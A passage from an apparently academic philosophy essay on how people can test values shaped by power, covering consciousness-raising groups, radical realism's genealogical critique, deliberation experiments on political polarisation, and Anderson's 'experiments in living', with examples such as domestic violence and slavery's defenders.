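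If Radha talked to other wives in her village, she might find that husbands beat the most obedient of them as often as the rest. She would then have less reason to think that obedience would protect her. But the women might all still think that a disobedient wife deserves a beating. People in the same position have different experiences, but they have often learned the same standards. Comparing experiences can therefore correct a mistake that comes from isolation more easily than one that everyone in the group was taught.

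A group can also go through Haslanger's steps and reach a bad conclusion. She mentions neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccination, and argues that nobody has to honour demands based on claims that the evidence refutes. Scott-Stevenson replies that such groups can test their claims too. He describes men's groups that begin with feelings of humiliation, meet in online forums away from women and feminists, and conclude that feminism oppresses them. Their favourite author, Warren Farrell, cites University of Michigan research in which the average man worked 61 hours a week and the average woman 56, including housework. Farrell also compares men with black Americans, whose shorter lives people accept as a sign of powerlessness, because men live shorter lives too.

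Farrell's figures could be correct without supporting his conclusion. Long hours don't show that feminism oppresses men, and men may die younger for reasons unrelated to a lack of power. The group needs assumptions that none of its members questions to get from the figures to the conclusion. Scott-Stevenson points out that feminist groups can make the same kind of mistake, for example by assuming that everyone is either a man or a woman.

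He suggests that groups should defer to the consensus of a diverse scientific community. Following Longino, he wants such a community to have public forums for criticism, to respond to that criticism, and to stop powerful members from having more intellectual authority than equally qualified colleagues. He admits that this would take away the authority Haslanger wanted the groups to have. Deferring to scientists also leaves some questions open, because they can find out how many hours men and women work but not how a couple ought to divide the housework.

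People have good reason to meet among themselves at first, since a wife may not describe a beating in front of her husband's brother. But a group that never takes its conclusions to anyone else has no way to discover mistaken assumptions that all its members share.

### Looking for beliefs that serve power

Haslanger's groups end by making moral claims. Enzo Rossi and Uğur Aytaç (2023) think social critics should begin without moral standards, because power is especially likely to have distorted those standards. They call this approach radical realism. Rossi (2025) illustrates it in *What Can Epistemic Normativity Tell Us About Politics?* with the belief that "father knows best". In a patriarchal society, people hold this belief because fathers teach it. The fathers are judging their own case, which makes them unreliable judges.

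The same reasoning applies to a whole society. Suppose a powerful group produces a story that justifies its position. Its members want the story to be true, so they are probably engaged in motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion that suits them. They can also spread the story widely and protect it from criticism. Rossi concludes that people who believe it for these reasons are not justified, even if it happens to be true. He uses epistemic standards, which concern whether people form beliefs in ways that tend to produce true ones, and doesn't tell anyone what to do about the powerful group.

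Investigating who spread a belief and who gained from it gives people the kind of independent reason for doubt that Vavova asks for, because they can do it without first deciding whether the belief is right. This would be easier with "father knows best" than with Helen's deference. Helen learned to defer from her mother, who had little power over anyone but her children, so someone would have to trace where her mother learned it.

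Rebecca Clark objects that this approach can lead people to reject true beliefs for which they have other good reasons. A father who warns his daughter not to swim in a flooded river benefits from her obedience, but he is also right about the danger. Rossi replies that the stories he criticises aren't like this. People may be able to give other reasons for them, but those reasons do little to explain why so many people believe them. He would need historical and psychological evidence for this in each case.

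The philosopher Matt Sleat questions whether epistemic standards are any less suspect than moral ones, since people have always fought over who counts as an expert and what counts as a fact. Rossi answers that epistemic standards need only be less prone to distortion than moral ones. He also acknowledges that his approach uses social science, which has its own hierarchies.

His answer is convincing for arithmetic, where mistakes soon cause trouble. It is less convincing for rules about whom to believe, which can serve the powerful as directly as any moral rule. Before the Civil War, courts in many American states did not allow black witnesses to testify against white people. A judge who followed that rule would have excluded the people who could have corrected him, and he might have thought he was being careful about evidence. In Radha's village, similarly, an elder's word about marriage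 presumably counts for more than a beaten wife's.

Sleat also objects that Rossi's test would make the justification of any hierarchy unwarranted. Rossi sees no problem with this and thinks Sleat's real disagreement with him is political. But surgeons teach medical students that surgeons should direct operations, which is in the surgeons' interest. If the test gives us as much reason to doubt this as to doubt "father knows best", we need another way to tell the two apart, such as comparing how many patients survive when someone else is in charge.

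### Talking with people who disagree

Ambardekar's best experimental evidence for reflecting together came from questions with right answers, but researchers have also studied how groups discuss politics. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to Texas for an experiment called "America in One Room". The participants spent a long weekend discussing immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. They read balanced briefing papers, talked in small mixed groups with moderators, and questioned experts who disagreed with one another. The researchers gave the same survey to the participants and to a control group of 844 people who didn't attend.

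Participants changed their views a lot on some of the most divisive proposals. The share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79% before the weekend to 40% afterwards. Among Democrats, support for giving newborn children government savings bonds fell from 62% to 21%. Members of each party also felt considerably warmer towards the other.

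The opposite happened in an earlier experiment where people talked only with others like themselves. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and put them in groups of about six from the same city to discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Most groups became more extreme, and their members agreed with one another more, even when they gave their opinions privately.

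Discussion can moderate people's views even without a mixture of opinions. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, published in 2015, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä assigned about 200 people either to mixed groups or to groups that shared their view. All the groups had a facilitator, information about the subject, and rules that required members to respect one another and give reasons. Opponents of immigration became more favourable to it even when they talked only with other opponents. In a later Finnish experiment on the Swedish language, Kim Strandberg and colleagues found that like-minded groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but not when they followed such rules.

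How people talk may therefore matter as much as whom they talk to. "America in One Room" can't separate these influences, because the control group had neither the briefing papers nor the discussions.

None of these experiments shows that people's values became sounder. Participants whose views move closer together may be moving towards the truth or away from it. A random sample of white voters in 1840 might have agreed on a compromise over slavery and come to like one another better. The participants in Texas were also all registered voters, so no undocumented immigrant could tell them what it would mean to go home and apply. Still, a random sample would give someone like Helen a good chance of meeting women who don't defer to their husbands, a chance her family and church never gave her.

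### When results count against a value

People can also test a value by living by it. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson points out that people often regret decisions they made carefully and with all the information available. Imagining how a rule would work is even less reliable. Following the American philosopher John Dewey, she therefore recommends "experiments in living", in which people try a rule and ask everyone who lives under it whether the results are acceptable.

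The end of slavery led to many such experiments, because every society that abolished it needed new terms for work. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines what happened in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Many white abolitionists had already decided what free labour should look like. Freed people disputed the terms, and in all three countries they gained more freedom than the abolitionists' arguments alone would have given them.

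But people can disagree about what an experiment has taught them. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, raises this difficulty for the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi's definition of progress as a process of learning and solving problems. Opponents of immigration also say they have learned from experience. Fuerstein thinks they are wrong because he rejects their moral and factual views, not because of how they reached them.

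Dewey offers a standard for judging the results. As Fuerstein interprets him, people make progress when they become more satisfied with their society after informed thought and sympathetic contact with others. This standard already includes some liberal values, because it counts everyone equally and gives weight to people's own judgment of their lives. Satisfaction also depends partly on what people believe is worth doing. Helen is satisfied because she thinks she is living as a good wife should. If she were miserable, her mother could tell her to try harder. Fuerstein describes traditionalists who similarly tell a group suffering under a tradition to follow it more closely.

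Defenders of slavery explained away evidence of suffering. They claimed that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, yet people kept escaping. In 1851, the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright attributed the escapes to a mental disease he called drapetomania. He thought owners could prevent it with kind treatment and, when slaves seemed sulky, whipping.

His theory could explain any number of escapes, but not the behaviour of people who were already free. Anderson points out that there was no steady stream of free workers going south to ask to be enslaved. If slavery had offered a better life, some of the poorest northern workers should have wanted it. Those who escaped slavery risked terrible punishment, so their decision is strong evidence of how bad their lives were. Most enslaved people stayed, but this is very weak evidence that they were content, because few had a realistic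 chance of getting away.

Slaveholders had claimed that slaves were content, so the escapes counted against them by their own standard. The escapes would not have contradicted a slaveholder who said only that God had given him the right to command. Results are therefore most useful against a value when its defenders have said whom it will benefit and how.

Suffering alone is not enough to judge a value by. John will be miserable for a while if he gives up cigarettes, and slaveholders were unhappy to lose their slaves. It also matters whether the suffering passes, who bears it, and how people fare under some other arrangement. John can look at people who stopped smoking a year ago, but Radha has no similar comparison if every husband she knows beats his wife.

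Radha could still learn something from Krishnan's behaviour. He says he beats her because she disobeys, and since he decides what counts as disobedience, he can find some after every beating. But suppose her sister-in-law notices that he beats her on the days he loses at cards, whatever Radha has done. Radha doesn't need a new idea of marriage to see that this contradicts his explanation. She may still believe that a disobedient wife deserves a beating, but she will have less reason to think she has been disobedient.

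Anna can run a fairer test by deciding in advance what would count as failure. For three months, she could ask for help on every second project and manage the others alone. Before starting, she should write down that she will compare the mistakes she makes and the nights she works late, and show the note to a colleague who doesn't share her contempt for asking. Otherwise, if the projects with help go better, she can decide afterwards that they were easier. If she does worse alone, she might still say that managing alone is worth the extra mistakes, but she could no longer defend it as the way to do good work, which is one of the reasons she has always given.
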